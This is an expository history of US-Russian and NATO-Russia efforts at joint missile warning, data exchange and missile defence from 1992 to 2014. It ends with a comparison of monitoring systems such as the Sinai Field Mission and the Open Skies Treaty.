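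## US-Russian projects for joint warning and defence after 1991

On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up, Russian President Boris Yeltsin called for Russia and the United States to operate a global missile defence together. Gorbachev had turned down a similar offer from Reagan at Reykjavik little more than five years earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Asks 80% Cut in Warheads for U.S., Russia*, Yeltsin also proposed that each country cut its strategic arsenal to as few as 2,000 warheads.

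Two days later, at the United Nations, Yeltsin said the system could use both American SDI technology and the results of similar Soviet work, and that other nuclear powers could help develop and run it. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System* described the proposal as "more an idea than a concrete plan".

### The Global Protection System

American aims had changed too, as President George H.W. Bush's administration no longer expected a massive attack from Moscow. It wanted a smaller defence against accidental launches and missiles from developing countries, and by May 1992 it was planning to invite Russia to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Invite Russian Role in 'Star Wars'* (1992).

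In the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* of 17 June 1992 (Public Papers of the Presidents), Bush and Yeltsin agreed to work with allies and other interested states on a concept for defending against limited missile attacks. A high-level group would explore an early warning centre, joint development of defensive technology, and the new or amended treaties that such a system would need.

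Officials from the two countries met in July and September, and by November three teams of experts were studying the idea. In the June statement, the two countries had not agreed to build anything or settled who would decide when to fire, although *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992) described it as an agreement to develop and deploy a jointly controlled system.

Deciding who could fire the interceptors would have been difficult even between friendly countries. In a 2003 memo, *U.S.-Russian Missile Defense Cooperation*, the Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev argued that Washington could hardly rely on Russian interceptors it had no power to launch, and that Moscow would not want to give the Americans even joint control through a second launch key. Russia would also have good reason not to shoot down a missile aimed at another country, since doing so could scatter radioactive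 or chemical debris on Russian soil. Pikayev added that when the two governments compared threats in the early 1990s, Russia did not regard the countries that worried Washington as dangerous.

President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and let the plan lapse, most likely because it conflicted with the ABM Treaty. Bush had been willing to consider changing the treaty, but Clinton wanted to keep it, and his administration gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not ban. Better relations had made a joint shield politically possible but also less urgent, and neither government had yet invested enough to make the plan hard to drop.

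### RAMOS, the two-satellite project

A smaller project, the Russian-American Observation Satellites (RAMOS) programme, survived the change of president. It was meant to improve both countries' ability to detect missile launches. A warning satellite identifies a launch by the heat of the rocket's exhaust, but sunlight glinting off clouds or water can produce a similar signal. Two satellites that view the same scene from different angles can measure height and movement in three dimensions, which makes it easier to tell a climbing rocket from a bright cloud.

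A. T. Stair, chief scientist of the RAMOS programme, had previously held the same post at a US Air Force laboratory. Stair (2023), in *Memories of Project RAMOS (Russian American Observation Satellites) 1991*, says a very senior American official asked him in 1991 to set up a joint project that would keep Moscow's best space scientists working with the United States. He originally planned for each country to build and launch its own satellite to the same specifications and share only the data. He chose to share information only, because exposing sensitive equipment would have caused nearly impossible problems. He and a colleague cleared the concept with Pentagon security officials in a two- or three-hour call.

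Russian security officials were harder to satisfy. Stair had approached Kometa, which built early-warning satellites, and a competing organisation that built spy satellites. When he brought their directors together, officers of the FSB, the successor to the KGB, announced that the Americans had broken Russian law and were under arrest. The directors argued that the law no longer existed, and after several hours the FSB backed down. It later allowed the Americans to work only with Kometa, because the other organisation's work was too secret.

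The scientists themselves cooperated well. Three times in 1995 and 1996, a Russian satellite and an American aircraft or satellite observed the same place at almost the same moment. The scientists hoped to study clouds over Oklahoma, California and Antarctica, but the sky was clear each time. A Russian-built sensor later flew on an American military plane and recorded about 30 hours of useful data.

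In July 2000 the Pentagon's missile defence organisation changed the design. According to Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS*, an account by a member of the American science team, Russia would build both satellites and launch them on Russian rockets. Each would carry Russian cameras and an ultraviolet sensor alongside American infrared instruments and an American camera. A joint centre in Moscow would control them, and the United States would pay for the whole programme.

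This turned a data exchange into a project that put American sensors inside Russian spacecraft. American arms-export rules now limited what the engineers could tell each other and which parts could fly. The two sides also had different approaches to design. The Americans worked out what the scientists needed to measure and then specified the hardware, while the Russians built the best hardware they could and left the scientists to make use of it. Agreeing on requirements took years longer than it should have. Pikayev notes that Russian companies could face prosecution for leaking sensitive technology unless the two governments signed an agreement on military-technical cooperation, and the United States had never signed one with any country.

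By early 2004 the expected cost had also nearly doubled, from the $344 million FlightGlobal had earlier reported to $670 million, of which the United States had already spent $120 million. In February the Pentagon announced that it would cancel the programme. The American team learned this from a press release while meeting their Russian partners in Utah. The official reasons were the delays and the lack of a government agreement covering the new design. The Pentagon said it could spend the money better on other joint projects.

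No replacement followed. According to SpaceNews, officials discussed a joint early-warning radar and the use of Russian rockets as targets in missile defence tests, but the proposal collapsed in late 2004. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who supported cooperation, blamed Pentagon lawyers. A Pentagon official said the plan's benefits had not seemed worth the cost.

The redesign made RAMOS depend on the kind of technology sharing that Stair had tried to avoid. The programme might have failed under the original design too, since Congress had cut its funding and each government had accused the other of losing interest. Lack of engineering progress did not cause the failure, since the joint team had completed a preliminary design review for the whole system in June 2003.

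### How a research rocket caused an alarm

Early warning systems try to guard against mistakes by using two detection methods, since a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same error in the other. American infrared satellites detect a launch within minutes, and ground radars confirm it about fifteen minutes before impact. An article from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Russia describes how this safeguard worked when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American command computer. The computer showed a massive Soviet attack, but the raw satellite data showed no missiles.

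Russia was less able to make this kind of check in the 1990s because the system it inherited from the Soviet Union had gaps in coverage. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a four-stage rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. An American and Norwegian team had launched it to study the northern lights, but it flew like a missile from an American Trident submarine. Norway had sent advance notice, but according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A Lost Communiqué*, the message had not reached the Russian military.

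The alarm reached Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. How close he came to ordering an attack is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that he was within eight minutes of doing so. But James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia never officially disclosed the details and that its military considered the incident proof that the system worked. The evidence shows that a single scientific rocket could set off an alarm at the highest level at a time when relations were unusually good, but not that Yeltsin was about to retaliate.

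Better data could have settled the matter sooner. A reliable report that one rocket had been launched from a known research range on land would have made a submarine attack much less plausible.

### The temporary centre in Colorado

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches. Talks on the details stopped the following spring, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two governments resumed cooperation because they worried about the year 2000 computer bug. A failing computer might report an attack that was not happening, though experts did not expect missiles to launch themselves.

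The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Eighteen Russian officers worked there with American officers from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. Each crew had three Americans, three Russians and two American military translators. The crews received data from the American command post at nearby Cheyenne Mountain. If the data indicated a launch, they were to discuss it and tell Moscow over a secure telephone line.

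The crews could share seven facts about a launch: its time, starting point and direction, the place and time of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. Russia supplied no electronic data, although its officers at home could report what they saw by telephone. Some analysts thought Russia did not want the Americans to learn how far its system had decayed.

The centre never had to resolve a false alarm, so nobody knows how well it would have handled one. It detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya, but these flew less than 500 kilometres and were outside its remit. The episode is slight evidence in the centre's favour, since Russian officers kept working there while their government was quarrelling with Washington over the war in Chechnya.

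### The Moscow centre that never opened

Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. It was much more ambitious than the Colorado centre:

| | Year 2000 centre | Joint Data Exchange Center |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An American air base | A separate building in Moscow |
| Planned duration | Less than four weeks | Ten years, renewable |
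| Source of data | American systems, plus telephone reports from Russia | Both countries' systems |
| Management | The host's military | Two heads with equal rights |
| Result | Completed its mission | Never opened |

The centre was a form of joint monitoring, but each country would process its own data before sharing the results. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) did not require either side to identify which satellite or radar had detected a launch. Reports would arrive in near real time "if possible".

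The exchange would start with intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and rockets that put objects into orbit. In a later phase, the two countries would add their other ballistic missiles that flew farther than 1,500 kilometres or higher than 500 kilometres. The final phase would include some launches by other countries, including any likely to confuse the other side's warning system.

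The rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 would not have had to be reported until a later phase, because it was not a weapon and did not put anything into orbit. The Russian officers could still have asked their American colleagues about it, since the centre's duties included resolving ambiguous situations. Having someone to ask might have been more useful than the automatic reports.

The agreement postponed some of the hardest practical questions. The two sides would split the costs equally, but they had not decided whether Russia could charge taxes and customs duties on the work. Before construction could start, they also had to agree on who would pay for any damage. Meanwhile, the chosen building stood empty on an overgrown lot, and by June 2001 local teenagers were reportedly drinking there.

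John Steinbruner, an American political scientist, explains in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that politics then made agreement less likely. George W. Bush's administration was more committed to missile defence than Clinton's, less interested in working with Russia and suspicious of Clinton's projects. When Bush first met Putin that June, there was no sign that they tried to settle the tax dispute.

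The legal disputes were real but probably not enough to stop two determined governments. The Pentagon was already spending large sums inside Russia to secure nuclear warheads, which raised similar questions about taxes and liability. The Colorado centre, which had a deadline that neither government could move, had avoided most of these problems by using an existing American base for a few weeks.

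The Obama administration tried again to open the Moscow centre. American officials later offered to share warning data there or near Brussels as part of a plan for NATO-Russia cooperation.

### What launch data can and cannot do

Launch data is most useful when both governments want to know the truth. If a third country fires a missile, or a radar operator mistakes a research rocket for an attack, neither the United States nor Russia gains by misleading the other, and even a rough report can help.

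Joint warning is much less useful when one side fears that the other is attacking. An American officer who says that no missiles have been launched may be telling the truth, but an American government planning a surprise attack would want him to say the same thing. Russia would need its own satellites and radars to check what he said.

In the earlier example, where both sides had 180 interceptors around their cities, a country that attacked first was hit by only 20 warheads. If the victim had detected the attack and fired all its missiles before they were destroyed, 820 of its 1,000 warheads would have landed. Reliable warning can cancel much of the advantage that missile defence gives an attacker. But the victim cannot depend on the attacker to provide that warning. A country that plans to fire within minutes of a warning is also more likely to start a war by mistake.

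Steinbruner thought the Moscow centre would probably help in normal times but could be dangerous in a crisis. Russia's forces were vulnerable, so it relied on being able to retaliate quickly. If American aircraft were operating near its borders, Russian commanders would need to know exactly how many missiles were coming and where they would land. The centre would report only whether there was one missile or several. It would round the launch direction to the nearest degree, leaving an error of up to about 50 kilometres to either side after a flight of 8,000 kilometres. The reports would also omit how uncertain each measurement was, so Russian officers would struggle to compare them with their own data. If the reports and the Russian data conflicted, the exchange could make the officers more suspicious.

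Steinbruner proposed sharing everything the sensors detected as soon as it became available, along with the software that interpreted it. He thought the two countries could do this without revealing how the sensors themselves worked. He also thought it was worth doing even though the United States would lose much of its ability to surprise Russia with a first strike. But the plan would work only if both sides were sure that nobody could falsify the data or cut it off at the start of an attack, and he did not explain how to guarantee that.

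More precise data also makes missile defences more effective. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study by American and Russian experts, explains that tracking a missile from several directions makes its path easier to predict. Interceptors then have a smaller area to search and are more likely to hit. The experts thought this could help both countries defend against regional missiles without giving either an advantage over the other. But Russian radar data would also make an American shield against intercontinental missiles more effective, and Russia might not want to improve a system that could one day stop its own missiles.

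The crude reports planned for Moscow would have largely avoided this problem, because they were too imprecise to guide an interceptor. They also would have done little to ease Russian fears of American missile defences, because a government cannot work out from a missile's launch time how many interceptors its rival will have in ten years. The two countries agreed only to consider exchanging data on launches of certain interceptors, and only during the second phase.

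Steinbruner believed that fully sharing tracking data could make a limited American defence acceptable to Russia. He thought Russian planners mainly feared an American first strike backed by a missile shield, and that a first strike would be harder if both countries saw every launch at the same time. He thought the United States would also have to agree to limits on its interceptors, as it had under the ABM Treaty.

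### Proposals for a centre with China

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Later that year, David Heiner, a recent graduate in international security, revived the idea in Small Wars Journal. His article, *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026), proposed that the United States and Russia set up joint data centres that China could later join.

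These centres would do much more than the one planned in 2000. Besides launch data, the countries would share telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits in flight) and observe each other's interceptor tests. Filters would protect the most sensitive information. A treaty would allow each country to add ground-based defences only as nuclear arsenals shrank. Heiner would defend retaliatory forces first and cities only after very deep cuts, which is also the safer order in the worked example.

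China is the main difficulty. Heiner wants it to pause its nuclear build-up while the United States and Russia reduce their arsenals to a similar size. He argues that this gives China something it has long wanted, but he says that Chinese officials see Western demands for transparency as attempts to probe China's capabilities and limit its rise. He concedes that no technical design can guarantee that China will take part.

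China could not tell from watching tests how many interceptors the United States would build, so the treaty limits would matter more than the centre. Those limits would also be much harder to negotiate than the tax and liability rules that helped keep the Moscow building empty.

A less demanding option would be for the United States, Russia and China to notify one another before their launches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this for long-range missiles in 1988, and Russia and China reached a similar agreement in 2009. Three-way notices would not require sharing sensor data or opening a new building, but each government would have to make sure the notices reached its radar operators. Norway notified Russia of a rocket launch in 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators.

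## NATO-Russia missile defence cooperation, 2007 to 2014

In early 2007, while the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow was still unopened, the Bush administration began negotiating to put ten interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic. The United States already had interceptors in Alaska and California, and officials wanted this "third site" to add protection against a future Iranian missile that could reach America. The Congressional Research Service's *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* gives a completion date of 2013 and a reported cost of at least $4 billion.

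Russia objected almost at once. Pifer (2012) explains in *Missile Defense in Europe* that Russian officials argued Iran was many years from building such a missile, so the interceptors could only be intended for Russian missiles. They also said that the number of interceptors could grow beyond ten. The Czech radar would cover every direction, and Pentagon officials later acknowledged that it could track objects in space over Russia as far as the Urals.

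In April 2007 the US Department of State said that the planned missile defence system would have no capability against Russian intercontinental missiles. This was probably an overstatement, since a later National Academy of Sciences study found that interceptors as fast as those planned for Poland could, at least in theory, have reached some of these missiles. But ten interceptors could not have blunted a large Russian attack, so Moscow's better argument was about what the United States might build later.

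### Gabala and Armavir

On 7 June 2007, at a summit in Germany, Putin offered Bush joint use of an early-warning radar that Russia leased at Gabala, Azerbaijan. In July, at Kennebunkport in Maine, he added to the offer a radar that Russia was building at Armavir, near the Caucasus. According to *Russia calls for cooperation* (2007), he also proposed reviving the Moscow data centre and opening a similar one in Brussels.

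Both radars faced south and covered Iran. Pifer thought they could probably detect and track an Iranian missile earlier than the radar the United States later put in Turkey. But they were early-warning radars, which spot a missile soon after launch and follow its general course, and they could not guide an interceptor to its target. The Czech radar would have tracked the missile more precisely and tried to pick out the warhead from the other objects flying with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reaffirms Europe Anti-Missile Plan*. A defence would work better with both kinds of radar, but the Russian radars could not replace the Czech one.

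The Jamestown Foundation's *Offer to Share Gabala Politically Astute, Practically Inadequate* listed three problems with the Gabala radar: its lease ran out in 2012, a Russian deputy prime minister had called it outdated, and Iran could hit it with short-range missiles. The Armavir radar was newer and on Russian soil, but Russian officers would still have controlled the data. The United States could use the Russian radars as a supplement and still have a working defence if it lost them in a crisis, but if it gave up its own radar, Moscow could withhold the data the interceptors needed.

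Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, called the Gabala radar "an additional capability". But Putin wanted Washington to freeze its plans during the talks and ultimately drop the Polish and Czech sites. He proposed that the two sides first use the radar's data to agree on how soon Iran could pose a threat. He said Iran would need three to five years to go from a first test to deployment, which would leave time to build defences. Interceptors could then be placed on ships, in southern Europe or in Iraq, and would attack missiles just after launch. The Arms Control Association noted that American programmes might not have such interceptors ready for testing until around 2014, and that Putin had made a similar proposal in 2000.

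The data would have been worth having, but Putin offered to share it only if the United States gave up a missile defence. Washington wanted the data in order to improve that defence.

In October 2007 the United States made a counter-offer. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the United States proposed that Russia monitor the interceptor and radar sites in Poland and the Czech Republic with technical equipment and post liaison officers at American sites, with reciprocal rights for Americans in Russia. It would discuss any major changes to the interceptor and radar sites with Moscow before making them. Russian officials soon accused the Americans of backsliding on these ideas. In April 2008 they still opposed the sites but agreed that such measures would be useful if both countries adopted them. The experts' group met ten times in a year without settling the matter. After Russia's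 war with Georgia in August 2008, the NATO-Russia Council suspended its work on defences against shorter-range missiles, which had included four joint exercises.

### Obama's four phases

President Barack Obama replaced the third site in September 2009. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran's short- and medium-range missiles were developing faster than expected and its intercontinental ones more slowly. The new plan, the European Phased Adaptive Approach, relied on the SM-3, a smaller naval interceptor that the United States would also base on land. Pifer gives this schedule, with estimated speeds:

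| Phase | Planned start | New interceptor | Speed (km per second) | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | SM-3 IA | About 3 | Ships in the Mediterranean |
| 2 | 2015 | SM-3 IB | About 3 | Ships and Romania |
| 3 | 2018 | SM-3 IIA | About 4.5 | Ships and Poland |
| 4 | 2020 | SM-3 IIB | 5 to 5.5 | Probably Poland |

Moscow at first seemed to find this less threatening than ten large interceptors in Poland. Relations were improving in other ways too, and in April 2010 the two countries signed New START.

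### Sectors or linked systems

NATO leaders decided in Lisbon in November 2010 to build a missile defence for all the alliance's European territory, with the American system as its main component. They also met Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, and the two sides agreed to assess missile threats together and study how they might cooperate. Medvedev suggested dividing the work by sector.

Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, told reporters that under this idea Russia would shoot down a missile crossing its territory on the way to the United States, and the Americans would do the same for one crossing their zone towards Russia (Weir, Christian Science Monitor). He compared the partners to two knights fighting back to back (Weiss 2011).

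Much about the plan remained vague. Weir describes two separate shields that would exchange data, while the National Academy of Sciences describes shared command and control. Rogozin said six days after the meeting that Medvedev had stated only principles and made no concrete proposal. According to AFP's *Russia made no missile defence offer to NATO* (2010), one principle was that the system must not endanger Russia's nuclear deterrent.

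On any of these accounts, Russia would have been responsible for stopping some missiles aimed at NATO countries. Zyga (2012), in *NATO−Russia Relations and Missile Defense*, calls this giving Russia "red button" rights. Pifer adds that some NATO members would have been inside the Russian sector. These members would have depended on Russia's willingness to fire and on Russian equipment, whose capability was uncertain. Russia said its S-400 interceptor could stop short- and medium-range missiles, but was still developing the S-500 for intermediate-range ones.

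Russia would have depended on NATO too, but it stood to gain because the plan would probably have kept American interceptors away from its borders. NATO would have had little reason to put them in a sector that Russia defended.

NATO rejected the plan because its members had promised to defend one another. In June 2011 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the secretary general, said the alliance could not "outsource" that obligation to a non-member. The next month the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, conceded that the two sides would not agree on sectors, according to RIA Novosti (2011).

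NATO proposed that it and Russia keep separate missile defences, linked by two centres staffed by officers from both sides. At the data centre, officers would combine radar and satellite reports into one picture of missile launches from the Middle East and send it back to both commands. At the planning centre, they would compare threat assessments and plan for cases where both sides' interceptors could reach the same missile. Neither side would need the other's permission to fire, since the missile's flight would be too short to allow time to ask.

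| | Medvedev's sectors | NATO's linked systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to fire | The side whose sector the missile crosses | Each side, for its own interceptors |
| Who depends on whom | Each relies on the other to stop some missiles aimed at it | Each gets better data, but can fire without it |
| Effect on American interceptors near Russia | Probably keeps them out of the Russian sector | None |
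| Decisive objection | NATO would not entrust its members' defence to an outsider | Russia would get no binding limits on the interceptors |

The practical details of NATO's plan were not the main difficulty. Pifer says that the Russians had suggested jointly staffed centres in late 2010, and that the American and Russian defence ministries reportedly agreed on many points in 2011. Retired officials and experts worked out further details. The Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative, a group from Russia, Europe and the United States, proposed centres in Warsaw and Moscow that would cover only missiles with ranges of up to 4,500 kilometres, which excluded the two sides' own intercontinental missiles. Another group suggested that military experts agree in advance on which side's interceptors would engage which missiles. That would have provided some of the coordination Medvedev wanted without a single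 commander or a Russian monopoly over any part of Europe.

Russia rejected the two centres as insufficient. They would have helped both sides defend against Iran while leaving the United States free to build as many interceptors as it liked.

### The legal guarantee

In the spring of 2011 Russian officials began asking for a legal guarantee that the United States would not direct its defences against Russian strategic missiles. They wanted "objective criteria" to go with it, meaning limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors.

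These limits mattered more than the guarantee. Russian officials said openly that they worried about future US administrations. A new president could drop a promise in a day, but adding many interceptors would take years. Zyga replied that even binding agreements can be scrapped, and the United States had already left one, the ABM Treaty. A treaty would still have given Moscow some warning, and any American build-up would have started from a lower level.

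The Obama administration offered a written political assurance, signed at the highest level. It refused a treaty because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve one, and Republicans opposed any limits on missile defence. In December 2010, while trying to win votes for New START, Obama had told the Senate that he planned to deploy all four phases in Europe.

The US and Russian governments came close to a compromise before Obama met Medvedev in France in May 2011. Officials provisionally agreed on a joint statement, but each delegation had stretched its instructions to do so, and the presidents did not issue it. The two sides later gave different accounts of who was to blame.

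On 23 November Medvedev announced that Russia would equip its missiles to get through defences and prepare to attack NATO's missile defence control systems, and that it might put short-range Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, next to Poland. Pifer notes that the Russian military was already doing most of this. The main exception was the Iskander threat, which alarmed nearby NATO members. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russia Missile Defense Talks Deadlock* reports that the American ambassador to NATO replied that the United States would deploy all four phases "whether Russia likes it or not".

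The head of the American missile defence agency, Patrick O'Reilly, had also invited Russian experts to bring their own sensors to SM-3 tests, where they could have measured the interceptor's speed. Russia had not accepted by the spring of 2012, perhaps because it could not learn from a test how many interceptors the United States might eventually build.

Pifer suggested that the United States could tell Russia each year how many interceptors, radars and ships it had and planned to have over the next ten years, and give notice of any changes. If American politics changed, the two countries could also sign a ten-year treaty limiting each to 100 to 125 interceptors with speeds of at least 5 kilometres per second. That limit would leave room for all the interceptors the United States planned to build in that class.

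A rough calculation shows how such a treaty could have helped Russia, which had about 1,425 warheads on its long-range missiles in March 2012. If an American first strike had destroyed 80 per cent of them, the same share of missiles as in the earlier example, Russia would have had 285 left. At least 160 of those would have got through 125 interceptors that could each stop one warhead at most, whereas 285 perfect interceptors would have stopped them all. The treaty would have protected Russia's ability to retaliate without requiring any cuts to the American plan, but Pifer thought that even this had no chance in the Senate.

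He also doubted that Russia was worried only about its deterrent. Moscow disliked American bases in countries that had joined NATO since 1999, and its military could use the dispute to ask for more money. Moscow may also have been waiting for the 2012 American election. Over the previous year, Russian officials had said little about the 30 larger interceptors in Alaska and California, although these were fast enough to engage intercontinental missiles. This suggests that the location of the European interceptors bothered Moscow at least as much as their capabilities.

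### Could the SM-3 catch a Russian missile?

American officials argued that an SM-3 interceptor in Poland could not catch a Russian missile bound for the United States. Missiles fired from western Russia at the United States fly roughly north or north-west, not over Poland. The defenders would also have to wait for the missile's engines to burn out before calculating its path. By the time the interceptor took off, the missile would be moving away from it at about 7 kilometres per second.

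Dean Wilkening, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that interceptors slower than about 5 kilometres per second, launched from in or around Europe, could not catch Russian strategic missiles in most cases. In the remaining cases, Russia could avoid interception by sending its missiles on higher trajectories or by aiming those in western Russia at the western United States. The National Academy of Sciences found that an interceptor in Poland would need to exceed 5.5 kilometres per second to reach a missile flying from Vypolzovo, in western Russia, to Washington. The interceptors in the first three phases were much slower than either figure. The expected speed of the SM-3 IIB, 5 to 5.5 kilometres per second, was between the two.

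Yousaf Butt, a consultant to the Federation of American Scientists, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, pointed out that SM-3s could also go on ships. SM-3s launched off the American coast would meet incoming missiles instead of chasing them, so interceptors with speeds of 4.5 to 5 kilometres per second might have some capability against them. This is consistent with Wilkening, who was writing about launches from Europe. Butt and Postol also argued that the SM-3 could not distinguish a warhead from a decoy and would never work reliably in combat. In their view, Russian planners could reasonably worry about where the ships might go, although the interceptors would not remove Russia's deterrent.

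Some Russians agreed that the danger was small. Yuriy Solomonov, who designed Russia's newest strategic missiles, told Putin in February 2012 that the threat from the European system was "absolutely far-fetched". Nobody could be certain about the fourth phase, because American engineers were still designing its interceptor.

In March 2013 the United States cancelled the SM-3 IIB, the interceptor that most concerned Moscow. The National Academy of Sciences attributes the decision to cost and technical problems. The cancellation did not ease the dispute. At a conference in Moscow that May, the Russian defence minister still called the missile defence problem critical, and the chief of the general staff threatened to leave New START.

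The technical complaint may have been a pretext all along, but cancelling one interceptor did not rule out a later expansion. Washington had made the decision by itself and could reverse it, and it still planned a base in Poland. Rogozin had asked in 2012 what would stop the Americans from adding fifth and sixth phases after the fourth.

### From deadlock to Crimea

Obama tried once more in April 2013, when his national security adviser took a message to Putin. According to press reports, Obama offered a legally binding agreement requiring the two countries to be open with each other about their missile defences. The agreement would have met Russia's demand for a legal commitment, but apparently not its demand for limits. In June Putin said the disagreements remained, though he accepted the need for more openness.

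In October 2013 Putin dissolved the Russian government's working group on missile defence cooperation with NATO. American and Russian officials held their last working-group meeting in New York in December. On 7 March 2014, after Russian forces had seized Crimea, the Pentagon suspended military contacts with Russia.

The remaining discussions were already deadlocked when the crisis over Crimea ended them. NATO had rejected the sector plan nearly three years earlier, and the two sides had been stuck on the legal guarantee since 2011. Putin claimed that disagreements over missile defence had partly prompted his decision to annex Crimea, but this is weak evidence of his motives because he had an obvious interest in blaming the West. In May 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister said that a compromise was still possible, but by then neither side had much reason to trust the other on missile defence.

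### The academies' study

The American and Russian academies of sciences began their joint study in early 2015, when political conditions, as the National Academy of Sciences acknowledges, made any cooperation impossible. The academies asked experts to compare three options: separate defences without cooperation, separate defences linked by joint centres, and a joint defence. The experts finished in 2017, but logistical problems delayed publication until 2021.

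They regarded the first as the natural result of existing hostility. Two countries that see each other as threats will cooperate only if both gain militarily and neither becomes better able to threaten the other. The experts found that the American defences planned for Europe would have a negligible effect on Russia's ability to retaliate. However, the bases in Romania and Poland would leave gaps in Europe's coverage if interceptors had to rely on their own site's radar to complete an interception. If more distant radars could guide them all the way, the SM-3 IIA could defend nearly all of Europe against the Iranian missiles in the study. Russian radar data could make this possible, but the United States could also use more forward-based radars of its own.

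The experts' recommendations came closest to the second option. They wanted a jointly staffed centre to share satellite and radar data in near real time, starting with the old plan for one in Moscow. Russian calculations suggested that, in a small attack on a Russian military-industrial centre, this could cut the interceptors needed against each missile from five to two or three. The American members had not reviewed that estimate in technical detail, and the study did not cover costs.

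The experts were open to jointly built and operated sensors, but did not recommend a joint missile defence system. They listed coordinated operations as a possibility for later, though they had not analysed them in depth and thought that many such measures would need more trust. They excluded cooperation against intercontinental missiles because it "would imply the equivalent of an alliance relationship".

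They thought sharing data on shorter-range missiles was safe partly because Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty barred both countries from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. That treaty collapsed in 2019, two years before the study appeared. If either country deploys such missiles again, the data it shares to stop an Iranian missile could also help its rival stop them.

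## Monitoring systems that rivals ran together or entrusted to others

Systems that detect troop movements or nuclear tests don't produce data that could guide an interceptor, unlike systems that track missiles. Egypt and Israel relied on a system for detecting troop movements in the Sinai desert from 1976. More than 30 countries photographed one another's territory from the air under the Open Skies Treaty, and a worldwide network still monitors for nuclear explosions.

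A joint or third-party monitoring system is useful only if a government believes its reports when it trusts its rival least. Whether it does depends on who owns the sensors, who sees the raw data and whether anyone could tamper with either. It also matters how much a government would lose by withdrawing.

| | Sinai Field Mission | Open Skies Treaty | International Monitoring System |
|---|---|---|---|
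| Who owned the sensors | The United States | Usually the country making the flight | Mostly the countries that host the stations |
| Who saw the raw data | American operators | The observing and observed countries, and any member that bought copies | Every country that has signed the treaty |
| Protection against tampering | People watching the same ground | Joint inspections, covered cameras and escorts on board | Digital signatures and tamper alarms |
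| What a party lost by leaving | The agreement that kept the other army back | Its flights over other members | Access to the other stations' data |

### Watching the Sinai passes

After the 1973 war Israel still held most of the Sinai, including the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for an army crossing the peninsula. Egypt wanted the Israelis to withdraw east of the passes. Israel feared a surprise attack and refused to give up its electronic listening post at Giddi. The CIA's official history *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* (2007) describes the compromise the two countries signed in September 1975. Israel would leave most of the area but keep its listening post, and Egypt would build a similar one at the other end of the Giddi Pass. United Nations troops would control a buffer zone around the two posts, while American civilians watched the passes and checked both posts.

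Israel wanted Americans because it remembered 1967, when UN peacekeepers left the Sinai at Egypt's request shortly before war broke out. The White House's *Proposal* (1975) addressed this worry. The United States could choose to withdraw its staff only if it decided that they were in danger or no longer necessary. It also promised to leave if both countries asked, but not if only one did.

The Sinai Field Mission, which could have at most 200 American staff, started work on 22 February 1976, the day the Israelis pulled back. It used 200 to 300 sensors in four fields, according to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998). Most detected vibrations, and in the desert soil they could pick up a vehicle at 500 metres or a person at 50 metres. The Americans placed them in strings of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle would set off the more distant sensors as well as the nearest, so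 the operators could roughly judge its weight.

The operators used the sensors mainly to find out where to look. About 6,000 vehicles a month had permission to drive through, and camels, gazelles and sonic booms also set off alarms. Operators in three watch stations identified the cause of each signal with binoculars by day and night-vision equipment after dark. If they saw an unauthorised movement, the mission could send the same message to Egypt, Israel and the UN within five minutes. American planners had wanted to report through the two listening stations, but Egypt and Israel insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries.

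Egypt and Israel kept the intelligence from their own stations secret. An American officer at each gate recorded every person, vehicle and weapon that entered or left, and a team inspected the inside about once a month. At the first inspection the Americans found several prohibited weapons at the Israeli station, which the Israelis removed within three days. Each country could therefore watch for military preparations deep in the other's territory with its own equipment and use the Americans as a check on the passes, so neither had to depend on a third party's reports for its survival.

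Egypt and Israel had to trust the Americans not to leave anything out. They received reports from the Field Mission, but not the raw data. The American contractor kept the paper charts from the sensors and destroyed them after 30 days unless an incident was still open. The United States also photographed the area from the air and gave both sides the results, but Vannoni says it filtered them first.

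The sensors had weak technical protection against tampering. They could not show whether anyone had interfered with them, and they sent their signals by unencrypted radio. An intruder might have faked or blocked a signal, but would have had trouble hiding a column of tanks from the people watching the road. Vannoni argues that simple equipment was an advantage, because both sides could understand it and a more advanced system would have made them suspect spying. The interference that did occur came from rodents, which gnawed the electrical connections, and Bedouin herders, who kept stealing the batteries from a television camera.

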